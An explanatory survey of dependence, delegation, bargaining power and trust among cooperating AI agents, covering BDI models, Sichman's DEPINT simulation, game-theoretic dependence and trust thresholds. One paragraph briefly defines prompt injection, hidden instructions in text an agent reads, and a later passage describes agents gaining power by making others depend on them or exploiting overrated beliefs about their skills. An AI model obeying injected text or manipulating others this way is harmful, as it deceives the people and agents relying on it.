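# Dependence, Delegation and the Limits of Autonomy among Cooperating AI Agents

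## What are autonomous agents, and why do they need one another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions. People, some robots and some computer programs are agents in this sense. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it makes its own choices, without someone directing each step. But few agents can reach all their goals alone. An agent may lack a skill, a tool or a permission that another agent has, so it asks for help, hands over work, makes promises and accepts rules. Each of these takes away some of its freedom to choose. From about 1990, a small group of researchers, most of them in Rome, developed a theory of how this happens among both people and software agents.

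Much of computer science adopted the definition of an agent that Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) gave in *Intelligent Agents*. Their agent runs without direct intervention by people or other systems and has some control over its own actions and internal state (autonomy). It exchanges messages with other agents (social ability), responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative (pro-activeness). They call this the weak notion of agency, and a fairly ordinary background program could satisfy it. Many researchers want a stronger notion that describes agents in mental terms, as having beliefs and intentions.

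Mental terms such as "belief" are useful for describing a system when it is so complex that even a complete mechanical account of its behaviour is too unwieldy to use for prediction. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss a simpler case, taken from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can describe a light switch, without contradiction, as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description is useless because everyone understands the switch well enough without it.

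### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

The theory of dependence bases its account of a single agent on the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s to explain how people reason about what to do. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned the model into a design for software. Their main example is an air traffic management system, then on trial at Sydney airport, which estimates when each aircraft will arrive, puts them in order and sends instructions to the pilots.

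Such a system needs beliefs because it cannot see everything at once. It gets wind readings from some aircraft at some places and times, and has to estimate the rest. A belief here is stored information about the world, which may be wrong, and it can be held in a variable or a database entry. The system also needs desires, which may conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway. Writers on dependence mostly speak of goals instead, meaning states of the world that the agent wants to bring about.

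An agent also needs intentions, though the reason is less obvious. Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent can't simply use what it knows and wants to work out the best action at every moment, because this takes time, during which conditions such as the wind can change. An agent that reconsiders at every step may never act on a choice while it is still valid, and one that never reconsiders will carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points that appeared, vanished and changed in value. They compared a "cautious" robot, which made a new plan at every change, with a "bold" one, which kept to its plan except at crucial moments. Ordinary software, which never replans, beat the cautious robot while the grid changed slowly but quickly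 fell behind once the grid changed fast. They conclude that an agent should have intentions, meaning courses of action that it commits to but can still drop.

Designers decide how firmly an agent commits to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that would conflict with its intentions. A single-minded agent gives up an intention when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change.

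An agent stores plans so that it need not work everything out afresh. In *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sichman and Demazeau (2001) represent a plan as a goal followed by the actions that achieve it, each with the resources it uses. In their smallest example, the goal is to go home, the action is to drive, and the resource is a particular car. They keep actions and resources separate because lending a resource often takes less effort than doing the work. Someone who needs a word translated into Portuguese can ask a bilingual colleague to do it, which interrupts the colleague, or can borrow the colleague's dictionary and look the word up.

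A task combines two of these elements. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a recent restatement of the theory from Rome, defines it as a pair

τ = (α, g),

where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. The action may stay undefined. "Look this word up in the dictionary and tell me what it says" fixes both parts, while "find out what this word means" fixes the result and leaves the action to whoever takes the job. It matters a good deal which of the two an agent receives when another agent hands it a task, since the second leaves it much more to decide.

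### Systems with many agents

Nothing so far requires a second agent. Georgeff and colleagues were writing for a panel whose organisers criticised the basic model for making no provision for dealing with other agents. Martha Pollack, a panellist, replied that a theory of how intentions focus reasoning need not supply a theory of social interaction and only has to be compatible with one. That seems right, but the social theory then has to come from somewhere else.

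A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. It is open when agents may enter or leave at any time and nobody controls the whole system. In *DEPINT*, Sichman (1998) built a small open system. When an agent joins, it sends the others a list of its goals, actions, resources and plans, and they reply with their own capabilities. When an agent leaves, it sends a message, and the others delete their entry for it.

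In an open system, the designer does not know which agents will be present and so cannot settle in advance who will work with whom. The agents have to form their own groups as they go. Their beliefs about one another will also often be incomplete or wrong. Sichman and Demazeau imagine an agent that learns that another was born in Brazil and infers that it speaks Portuguese. The inference fails if the other agent left the country at age one.

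### Interference and complementary skills

Sichman, following earlier work with Rosaria Conte, describes two approaches that early researchers took to such systems. The first starts from conflict. Each agent has its own aims, and the presence of others limits what it can achieve, so the agents need conventions and constraints to avoid interfering with one another. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the natural tool for this.

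*Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) shows what the approach can do. Two agents each choose between moves A and B without seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first agent's gain and the second is the second agent's.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays A** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent plays B** | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

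The first agent does better with A whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0). The second agent can foresee this, so it plays B and gets 2 instead of 1. Both get 2, although the bottom left cell would have given them 3 and 5. Rosenschein and Genesereth let each agent announce the combinations of moves it would accept, and bind both agents to any combination that appears on both lists. The two can then agree on the bottom left cell.

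The second approach, taken by Sichman and the Rome researchers, starts from what each agent lacks. Agents have different skills, and an agent that cannot reach a goal alone may reach it with another's help, so the presence of others adds to what it can do. The two approaches partly overlap, since the agents in the table also gain from dealing with each other. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* uses the word "interference" for both effects, positive when one agent's action favours another's goal and negative when it hampers it. The table gives the gains as numbers but does not include the skills, plans or resources that would show who needs whom, and so why these two agents should deal with each other at all. The second approach tries to explain this through dependence. One agent depends on another when it lacks the means to reach a goal and the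 other has them.

### Why the theory does not assume benevolence

Rosenschein and Genesereth observed in 1985 that almost everyone working on systems of several agents assumed the agents would help one another. Researchers gave their agents identical or compatible goals, and each agent did whatever the others asked. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption and objected that it fails in most real settings. Their examples include vehicles from two allied armies that meet on a battlefield with different orders, and automated secretaries that have to agree on a meeting while each represents its own employer.

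Agents with compatible goals won't necessarily help one another, just as a neighbour whose goals are compatible with mine may still have better things to do than mend my roof. Wooldridge and Jennings define benevolence as the absence of conflicting goals, so their conclusion that every agent will always try to do what others ask does not quite follow. Sichman and Demazeau base their argument on this. Every service takes effort or resources from the agent that provides it, so a designer cannot take cooperation for granted.

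There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that agents are benevolent. *Strategic Social Planning* (Miceli and Cesta, 1993) defines an agent as benevolent towards another, for some goal, if believing that the other has the goal is enough to make it adopt the goal too. If every agent were like this, an agent that needed help would only have to find someone with the right skill. Without benevolence, it also has to find someone willing. In the paper's example, John wants to send a message, but the e-mail server is down, and Carol can restart it but he cannot. John might wait, if he knows that Carol needs her e-mail too and will restart the server for her own sake. He might ask her, if restarting servers is part of her job. Or he might offer an exchange, since Carol needs help with some ancient Greek and he reads it well.

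Dropping the assumption of benevolence does not make the agents hostile. Carol may still be benevolent, and John may count on that where he has grounds to. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, describes agents as "autonomous and not necessarily benevolent", which leaves open that some are. Sichman's agents decide for themselves whether to help, but Sichman still assumes that they never deliberately give one another false information, which is also a strong idealisation.

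Sichman and Demazeau reduce the theory to two questions. The first is why an autonomous agent would interact with others, and the answer is that it depends on them. The second is how it gets another agent to take on its goal, and the answer is social power, which an agent has over another that depends on it.

### Where the theory came from

Cristiano Castelfranchi published a first account of social power in 1990 and, with Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta, a formal treatment of dependence in 1992. All three worked at the Italian National Research Council in Rome, as did Conte. *Foundations for Interaction*, by Castelfranchi, Cesta and colleagues, claims that any theory of interaction among autonomous agents presupposes a theory of their interdependence. Jaime Sichman and Yves Demazeau, a researcher in Grenoble, then turned the theory into one a program could run. A first version, published with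 Conte and Castelfranchi as *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (1994), added plans, which the 1992 treatment had lacked. Rino Falcone joined Castelfranchi in the later 1990s to work on delegation, or handing over a task to another agent. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, from the same period, presents delegation and goal adoption (taking on a goal because another agent has it) as the ingredients of commitments and contracts, and then of exchange, cooperation and organisation.

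### Agents built on language models

The agents of 2026 are instead built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A second program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the user's instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. After a request, the second program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

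Larger jobs often involve several such agents. An orchestrator splits up the job and gives the parts to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop and returns a result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this arrangement hierarchical, as opposed to one among peers, and describe the division of work in current systems as "hard-coded and highly constrained". In the older vocabulary, most of these systems are closed, because one developer chooses the members, and their agents are benevolent, because a sub-agent normally does what the orchestrator asks. Tomašev and colleagues expect that to change as agents come to act for different users and companies, with aims that the other agents do not know.

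Two standards make it easier to connect agents that different people have built. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives programs a common way to offer tools and data to a language-model agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, covers messages between agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, and other agents can then send it tasks, much as a newcomer to Sichman's system introduced itself to the rest. Connecting agents also exposes them to a new kind of attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or other text that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

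Agents of this kind are now available to the general public as personal assistants that can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 survey with an imagined assistant that reads an e-mail accepting its user's paper for a conference and starts looking into travel without being asked. An agent built on a language model can do that today and also buy the ticket, if the airline accepts purchases from agents.

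## When does one agent depend on another?

One agent depends on another when it lacks the power to do something and the other's power can make up for that lack. Dependence is always specific to a task, a time and a set of circumstances. John depends on Carol to restart the e-mail server, but only until it is running again, and only as long as nobody gives him the rights to restart it himself. Carol, in turn, depends on John to read ancient Greek.

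Sichman and Demazeau give a formal definition. Agent i depends on agent j for goal g, according to plan p, when

p achieves g, and p contains an action a such that i cannot do a and j can.

They add that i must have the goal and must have no plan that would let it achieve the goal alone. A parallel definition covers resources, with "controls" in place of "can do", but most of their theory uses only actions.

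### Kinds of dependence

This definition covers strong dependence, in which an agent cannot reach its goal without help. In weak dependence, the agent could manage alone but would do better with help. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) takes the distinction from an earlier account of trust by Falcone and Castelfranchi. Weak dependence is probably very common among people. Someone who hires an accountant could often do the tax return alone, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Under Sichman and Demazeau's definition, this person is independent of the accountant because they have at least one plan they can carry out alone. The *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016), which sets out a notation for planning systems of people and software, uses a looser definition, in which one actor depends on another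 if it "cannot or chooses not to" do the thing itself.

Dependence is objective in that it holds whether or not anyone knows about it. A patient may depend on a surgeon they have never heard of, because no one else can perform the operation, but they will not call that surgeon. To predict what agents do, we therefore need subjective dependence, which is dependence as an agent believes it to be. A designer draws an iStar diagram from the outside, for all the actors at once. In Sichman's DEPINT, each agent works out who depends on whom from its own beliefs about the others, so two agents may disagree.

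Dependence can also be unilateral, when one agent needs another that does not need it, or run both ways. In mutual dependence, two agents need each other for the same goal. Sichman and Demazeau, in *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, describe a PhD student who needs an advisor's signature to enrol at the university. The advisor signs because the research team could use the student's help. In reciprocal dependence, two agents need each other for different goals, as John and Carol do. Mutual dependence leads to cooperation and reciprocal dependence to exchange. Exchange is riskier, since one agent has to go first and the other may not return the favour.

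An agent with several possible helpers may need only one of them or all of them. In an OR-dependence, any one partner will do, as when three colleagues can all translate the same letter. In an AND-dependence, the agent needs every partner, as when a contract requires two signatures. A single plan can contain both if several agents could do one step but only one agent can do another.

### How an agent works out whom to ask

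Sichman's agents follow a procedure he calls a social reasoning mechanism. Each agent keeps an "external description", a private record with an entry for every agent it knows of, including itself. Each entry lists that agent's goals, actions, resources and plans, and the source of each piece of information.

The agent builds its dependence network from this record. The network lists the agent's plans for each of its own goals, the actions in each plan that the agent cannot do, and the agents that can do each of those actions. If no agent can do an action, the network shows "unknown" instead. A plan is feasible if every action in it can be done by some agent in the system, and a goal is achievable if at least one plan for it is feasible.

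The agent then places itself in one of four goal situations:

- No goal (NG): it does not have the goal.
- No plan (NP): it has the goal but no plan for it.
- Autonomous (AUT): it has a plan that it can carry out alone. "Autonomous" here only means self-sufficient.
- Dependent (DEP): it has plans, but every one of them needs an action that it cannot do.

If an agent is dependent, it then compares itself with each of the other agents. Using its own plans, it checks whether it needs the other agent and whether the other agent needs it. If the dependence runs both ways, it repeats the calculation with the plans it believes the other agent has. If the result is the same, it concludes that the other agent is also aware of the dependence, which Sichman calls "mutually believed". Otherwise the dependence is only "locally believed". The comparison has six possible results.

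| Dependence situation | What agent i concludes about agent j and goal g | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually believed mutual dependence (MBMD) | They need each other for g, by both agents' plans | 1 |
| Mutually believed reciprocal dependence (MBRD) | i needs j for g and j needs i for another goal, by both agents' plans | 2 |
| Locally believed mutual dependence (LBMD) | They need each other for g, but only by i's plans | 2 |
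| Locally believed reciprocal dependence (LBRD) | i needs j for g and j needs i for another goal, but only by i's plans | 3 |
| Unilateral dependence (UD) | i needs j for g, and j does not need i for anything | 4 |
| Independence (IND) | i does not need j for g | Not a candidate |

The last column ranks potential partners in the agent's order of preference. A partner with the same goal has no reason to fear that the proposer will take its help and give nothing back, so the agent prefers mutual dependence to reciprocal dependence. A partner that already knows about the dependence needs no convincing, so the agent prefers a mutually believed dependence to a locally believed one. MBRD and LBMD each have only one of these advantages, and Sichman and Demazeau do not rank one above the other.

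An agent that takes the initiative picks the most important of its achievable goals, then the least demanding feasible plan for that goal, and then the best partner. If the partner refuses, it tries the next one. When it runs out of partners, it drops the plan, and when it runs out of plans, it drops the goal.

An agent that receives a proposal first checks whether the proposer is wrong about what it can do. If so, it refuses and explains the mistake. Otherwise, it refuses if it does not have the proposed goal or can reach it alone. It accepts if it has the goal but no plan, because joining makes the goal achievable. If it depends on others to reach the goal, it works out which partners it would have approached itself and accepts only if the proposer is one of them.

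### The research laboratory

Sichman tests this on a simulated laboratory of five researchers. The numbers in brackets show how important each goal is to ag5, which takes the initiative in the runs below.

| Agent | Goals | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| ag5 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems (20); write a paper on multi-agent systems and social simulation (30); review a paper on object-oriented programming (10) | Writing about multi-agent systems; judging papers on multi-agent systems and on object-oriented programming |
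| ag6 | Write a telecommunications paper; review papers on signal processing and on software engineering | Writing about telecommunications and judging papers on it; LaTeX (typesetting) |
| ag7 | Write a signal-processing paper; review papers on telecommunications and on software engineering | Writing about signal processing and judging papers on it; LaTeX |
| ag8 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems | LaTeX |
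| ag9 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems and social simulation | None listed |

Agents ag8 and ag9 have no plans for their goals. Agents ag6 and ag7 each want to review a paper that only the other can judge. Both infer a mutually believed reciprocal dependence, and Sichman expects them to exchange help. Both also want to review a paper on software engineering, but they need help with it and nobody in the laboratory can judge it.

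In the first run ag5 is alone. Both of its papers need LaTeX, which it does not know, and the paper worth 30 also needs a section on social simulation that it cannot write. It can complete only the review, worth 10, so it does that.

Then ag6 and ag7 arrive. Both know LaTeX, so the paper worth 20 becomes achievable, and ag5 switches to it. But ag5 has nothing that either of them needs, so it classes its dependence on each as unilateral. It asks ag6 and then ag7, and both refuse because the proposal offers them nothing. With no partners left, ag5 drops the plan and then the goal, and returns to the review.

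DEPINT can therefore count a goal as achievable even when the agents with the missing skill have no reason to help. Since every agent follows the same rule for accepting proposals, ag5 could apparently have predicted both refusals from what it already knew. If the mechanism had checked whether partners would be willing before choosing the goal, ag5 could have avoided making those two proposals.

When ag8 joins, ag5 finds a partner that knows LaTeX and wants the same paper. By ag5's plan, each needs the other, because ag5 can write the section and ag8 can typeset it. So ag5 prefers ag8 to the two unilateral partners and sends it a proposal, which ag8 accepts because it has no plan of its own. The mutual dependence is only locally believed. Objectively, ag8 needed ag5 from the start, but without a plan it couldn't know which skill it was missing.

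### How agents find their mistakes

For the last run, Sichman removes ag6, ag7 and ag8, adds ag9, and makes ag5 wrongly infer that ag9 can use LaTeX and write the section on social simulation. The paper worth 30 now looks achievable to ag5, so it asks ag9 for the social simulation section and offers the multi-agent section in return. Agent ag9 has no plan and would have accepted if it could write the section. Because it can't, it refuses and sends ag5 a message correcting the belief.

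Now ag5 has to decide whether to trust its own inference or ag9's message. Under the rule, the best source about any agent is that agent itself, followed by the reasoner's own inferences, then its perceptions, and finally what other agents say. So ag5 deletes the skill from its entry for ag9, looks for another partner, plan or goal, and ends up with the review again.

The first part of this rule follows from two assumptions, that agents know themselves perfectly and that they never deliberately give false information. Without the second assumption it would be a bad rule because, as Sichman and Demazeau point out, an agent could claim skills it lacks to gain power over the others, and their agents would believe it. They simply stipulate that inference ranks above perception, which looks odd because their own example of a faulty source is the inference about the Brazilian who left the country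 as a baby.

Two agents can also discover an error by comparing their conclusions. If i infers a mutually believed mutual dependence with j, but j does not infer one with i, then at least one of them has a wrong or incomplete entry for the other. The same is true if both infer a *locally* believed mutual dependence. In that case, i's conclusion implies that the dependence does not follow from j's plans, but j derived it from those plans.

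All of this requires one agent to approach the other, but Sichman and Demazeau found a case in which that may never happen. Suppose agent i needs agent j for some goal but does not know that j has the right skill, while j can reach the same goal alone. Agent i sees no reason to ask j, and j does not need help, so they may never find out that j has power over i. This seems to me the most serious limit of the method, because the agents correct their beliefs only through proposals, and their beliefs determine which proposals they make.

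### Gaps in the definition

d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, rewrote the 1994 version of the mechanism in Z, a language for specifying software with set theory and logic, and found several places where the definitions were ambiguous or gave odd results.

One of these concerned skills that both agents have. In the 1994 version, an agent that could not carry out a plan alone depended on anyone who could do any action in the plan, including actions it could do itself. For example, a host who can cook but has no dining room would depend on every other cook in town. d'Inverno and Luck proposed counting only actions that the other agent can do and the first cannot. Sichman and Demazeau's later definition, given at the start of this section, includes that condition.

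They also asked whether it is enough for one plan to need the other agent. Suppose a traveller can get to the station if Ann drives or if Ben rows, and can neither drive nor row. By the original definition the traveller depends on both of them. d'Inverno and Luck call this only a possibility of help, and reserve "dependence" for the case where every plan needs the other agent:

for every plan p for g, there is an action a in p such that i cannot do a and j can.

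By this definition the traveller depends on neither Ann nor Ben, which is reasonable, since either could drop out. But the definition does not handle every OR-dependence. Agent ag5 has only one plan for its paper, and both ag6 and ag7 know LaTeX, so ag5 still depends on each of them, although it needs only one. To be irreplaceable, an agent must also be the only one who can do the action.

Reciprocal dependence had a similar problem. If an agent reasons only with its own plans, and only about goals it currently wants, it can discover an exchange only when it wants both of the goals involved, so it misses ordinary bargains in which each side wants just one. Sichman's laboratory avoids this by giving agents plans for goals they do not have. Agent ag6 knows how to review a telecommunications paper but does not want to, so it can see that ag7 needs its help.

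The remaining objections are about what a plan can express. A plan cannot have two agents do the same action at the same time, so it cannot describe two people lifting a table. Nor can it represent a printer that several people share, or one that the manager may always use first. d'Inverno and Luck suggest writing a plan as a sequence of steps, where each step is a set of simultaneous actions and each action either names the agents or objects that will perform it or leaves them open. Such plans can describe joint work, but d'Inverno and Luck only sketch how to redefine dependence using them.

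### Dependence in games

In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, Grossi and Turrini (2011) defined dependence in terms of games. They did so because dependence theory, they wrote, had several versions but no unified form, and its supporters relied mainly on computer simulation to predict behaviour. They also thought researchers on multi-agent systems were mistaken in often treating dependence theory and game theory as rivals.

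Take a game, and an outcome in which each player has chosen a strategy. Player i depends on player j for that outcome if j's strategy is the best one *for i*, given what everyone else is doing. In symbols, with σ for the chosen strategies, σ′ⱼ for any other strategy of j, σ₋ⱼ for the choices of everyone except j, and o for the resulting outcome,

o(σ) ≽ᵢ o(σ′ⱼ, σ₋ⱼ) for every σ′ⱼ,

where ≽ᵢ means "i likes at least as much". The usual notion of a best response is the special case in which i and j are the same player. So if every player depends on itself, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and the outcome is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

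The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this works. The first number in each cell is the row player's gain.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect, each does what is best for itself and depends only on itself. If both cooperate, each does what is best for the other rather than for itself, so Row and Column depend on each other and form a cycle. Grossi and Turrini call an outcome reciprocal when every player belongs to such a cycle, counting a player that depends on itself as a cycle of one.

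Their main theorem is that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when some reassignment of strategies among the players would turn it into an equilibrium. In their illustration, a passerby offers two horsemen $100, to go to the owner of the *slower* horse. Each rider holds back and the race never finishes. A second passerby tells them to swap horses, and now each rides the other's horse as fast as possible so that his own will be slower. If the prisoners could similarly choose each other's moves, each would choose cooperation for the other, and both would get 2 instead of 1. The swap has to bind them both, as in the deals that Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed.

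The method works for any number of players. In another example, three jurors all want a guilty verdict, but each would prefer to vote "innocent" while the other two vote "guilty". If all three vote "guilty", each gets a payoff of 3, and the dependences form a cycle that includes all three jurors. Two jurors can also make a pact without the third. If both vote "guilty", each gets at least 2 whatever the third does, compared with 1 if all three vote "innocent".

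Grossi and Turrini's account gives dependence theory a proper mathematical basis. Sichman says informally that an agent depends on another that can help it reach a goal *or prevent it from doing so*, but Sichman's formulas cover only help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player needs the other to refrain from doing harm, and Grossi and Turrini's definition also covers this case without any change.

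However, the definition starts from a complete list of outcomes and everyone's preferences among them. It leaves out skills, plans and resources, so it can't be used to explain why one player's choice matters to another. An agent that has just entered an open system can also get a list of who can do what much more easily than a table of everyone's preferences. I would use Sichman's approach to find possible partners, and the game-theoretic one to study what they might agree on once it is clear what each stands to gain or lose.

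### Dependence and probability

Both accounts treat dependence as either present or absent. Huang and colleagues instead use probabilities, in a setting where events may be random and agents cannot observe everything. In their example, a game, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn their combined money into $40 and then either split it equally or keep it all.

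In their formula for strong dependence, Bel means that agent A believes it will reach a result ψ with at least probability q. Can means that, by A's beliefs, B could adopt an intention that would give ψ at least that probability. A strongly depends on B for ψ when

(not Bel and Can) or (Bel and not Can).

They explain that in the first half, the probability will be too low unless B adopts the right intention, and in the second, it will be high enough unless B adopts a certain intention. Either way, B controls whether A gets what it wants. Bob strongly depends on Alice in this way to make a profit, and she depends on him in much the same way once she has invested.

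For weak dependence, A compares two estimates. The first is the probability of success if B changes its intention, averaged over B's possible intentions according to how likely A thinks each one is. The second is the best probability of success A could get by changing its own intention. If the first is higher, A is better off relying on B. This formal definition of weak dependence covers the accountant from earlier. Huang and colleagues note that where payoffs are available, A could compare expected gains instead of probabilities.

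They prove that no general algorithm can decide whether a formula in their logic of belief and trust is true of a given system, even when the formula concerns only one agent's beliefs. Restricted versions are decidable, and for one narrow class of formulas the check takes only polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the system gets larger. Sichman's agents have a simpler computation, since they only have to look through lists.

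### Coalitions of more than two

Sichman's system, DEPINT, allows only two partners in a coalition and does not handle simultaneous proposals. The dependence network can show that a plan needs LaTeX from one agent and a section from another, but ag5 has no way to recruit both. Even in the run with ag9, where ag5 believed it needed two actions from the same partner, its proposal named only one of those actions. Sichman thought it would be fairly easy to extend the system to larger coalitions. An agent would collect partial engagements from several partners and cancel them all if it could not find someone for every action. It would also have to consider whether a partner had already joined another coalition for the same goal.

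Two decades later, *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) took up the problem of larger coalitions. It represents each agent as a separate body of knowledge, possibly with its own logic, and each dependence as a rule that carries information from one agent to another. An algorithm then searches for every combination of beliefs that is consistent with all the rules, and each combination corresponds to one possible coalition. The designer can choose among these coalitions by a further requirement, such as low power consumption if the agents are robots.

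They also drop the assumption that an agent that can do an action will succeed at it. They give each dependence a degree of certainty and compare coalitions by how certain they are to achieve each goal. Sichman and Demazeau had instead wanted to measure how dependent an agent is, and suggested looking at the importance of the goal, the number of actions and resources the plan needs, and the number of agents that could supply what is missing.

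## How do bargaining power and trust decide who works with whom?

If John needs Carol to restart the e-mail server, Carol has social power over him. She can help, refuse, or ask for something in return. *A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2018) traces the idea that power comes from dependence to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that "X has power" is meaningless unless we say over whom. According to Emerson, A depends more on B when A cares more about the goals B can help with, and less when A has other ways to reach them.

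Bozzo and Franceschet use chains of traders to show how alternatives affect bargaining power. Each trader can deal with only one neighbour at a time. In the chain A–B–C, B is strong because A and C have nobody else to trade with, and B can drop either of them for the other. If D joins next to C, B loses some of this power, since C can now trade with D instead. In the longer chain A–B–C–D–E, C is in the middle but is weaker than B and D, because each of them can trade instead with someone at the end of the chain who has no other partner.

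### Measuring the power to negotiate

Carol's power over John is only half of the story, because she needs his Greek. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi propose a measure of how well placed an agent is to get a task done by offering something in return. They call it the objective potential for negotiation. For agent i and task τₛ, it is

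OPN(i, τₛ) = Σₗ [ObjDep(l, i, τₖ) × DoA(l, τₛ) × DoA(i, τₖ)] / (1 + pₛₗ).

The sum runs over every agent l that can do the task. The other terms are:

- ObjDep(l, i, τₖ) is 1 if l depends on i for some task τₖ of its own, and 0 if it does not.
- DoA is an agent's degree of ability, meaning the probability (from 0 to 1) that it would succeed at the task.
- pₛₗ is the number of rivals, meaning other agents that want l's help at the same time and could also do something for l.

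Suppose that two more colleagues, Dan and Eve, can restart the server. The numbers here are invented.

| Colleague | Ability to restart the server | Needs from John | John's ability to do it | Rivals | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.9 | A Greek translation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 / 1 = 0.72 |
| Dan | 0.8 | A repaired spreadsheet | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.20 |
| Eve | 1.0 | Nothing | – | 0 | 0 |

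John's potential is 0.92. Eve is the best at the job but adds nothing to his potential, because John has nothing to offer her. If two other people who can each do something for Carol also start asking her for help, her contribution falls from 0.72 to 0.72 / 3 = 0.24, and John's potential falls to 0.44. Potential can be as high as the number of colleagues who can do the task and also need John, which is two here, so it isn't a probability.

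The formula agrees with most of what Bozzo and Franceschet conclude about their chains. If every ability is 1 and all neighbours need each other, B scores 2 in the chain of three and 1.5 in the chain of four. In the chain of five, B still scores 1.5 and C only 1. But Bozzo and Franceschet argue that B should be stronger in the chain of five than in the chain of four, because C is weaker there. The formula misses this because it counts C's other options but doesn't measure how good they are. It also leaves out how much the partner values its goal, which was half of Emerson's account and which Falcone and Castelfranchi leave to future work.

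Agents negotiate based on what they believe, so Falcone and Castelfranchi add a second version of the measure. It counts a partner only if both sides believe that the partner can do the task and needs something from the agent. If Dan doesn't know that John can repair spreadsheets, John's potential drops to 0.72. A colleague who *wrongly* thinks she needs John still adds nothing, because the formula multiplies by actual dependence. That seems too strict, since she might well restart the server for him.

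### Making others depend on you

An agent can also try to change who depends on whom. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways. One is to take away the other agent's means, or make it believe it has lost them. For instance, a contractor who leaves no documentation makes it hard for the client to maintain the system without him. Another is to give the other agent a new goal that it can't reach alone, as much advertising does. An agent can also make itself look more able or willing to help, or make its rivals look less so.

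An agent can gain bargaining power by signaling that it exists and what it can do, since even a skilled newcomer has none while nobody knows about it. Signals such as certificates are convincing partly because they are hard to get, and they usually involve a third party that the others must also trust. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI agents could carry such credentials, signed by other agents.

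Many of these methods work just as well when the belief is false. An agent that finds out that others overrate it can acquire the missing skill or exploit the mistake and count on the others being bad at checking.

### From trust to reliance

If John believes that he depends on Carol, he already believes that she is able to restart the server. He doesn't yet know whether she will. Trust, in this theory, combines the two beliefs. Falcone and Castelfranchi define the degree of trust as

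believed ability × believed willingness,

and they count an agent as trustworthy for a task only if its ability and its willingness each pass a threshold. It is useful to keep the two apart because they call for different remedies. John may be able to win over a reluctant expert by offering something in return, but no offer will teach a willing friend to restart a server. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, also include opportunity. Carol may be both able and willing, but on a plane.

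Carol may be willing because she needs John's Greek, but only if she trusts him to keep his side of the bargain, just as his plan depends on his trust in her. Trust doesn't always involve an exchange, however. Someone who asks a stranger for directions trusts the stranger without offering anything.

John can trust Carol without relying on her. He relies on her once he decides to leave the server to her and acts on that decision, for example by no longer looking for another solution. From then on, he is worse off if she fails. The decision depends on more than trust. John may trust Carol completely but not need her, and if there is nobody else to ask, he may rely on someone he hardly trusts.

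### How much trust should an agent demand?

*Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (Falcone and Sapienza, 2023) uses a simulation to test whether agents do better by being choosy. Six agents move blocks onto a table. Three "humans" can move cylinders and cones, and three "robots" can move cubes and spheres. Each agent must separately achieve the same goal of stacking two blue blocks and putting two light blocks on the table. An agent may lack a plan, a block, or the ability to move one, so it posts requests on a shared blackboard and looks for someone who needs its help in return. Falcone and Sapienza call any two-way dependence "mutual", but in the previous section's terms these dependences are reciprocal, since each agent is pursuing its own goal.

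Each agent has a competence between 0 and 1, which nobody can see directly. The others estimate it from the successes and failures they have observed:

estimated trustworthiness = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

An agent with no record starts with a trust estimate of 0.5. Falcone and Sapienza gave each agent a trust threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and agents deal only with partners whose estimate is above that threshold. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 won't deal with a newcomer until it has seen at least three successes, which bring the estimate to 0.8. The simulation leaves out willingness because Falcone and Sapienza assume that no agent is malicious.

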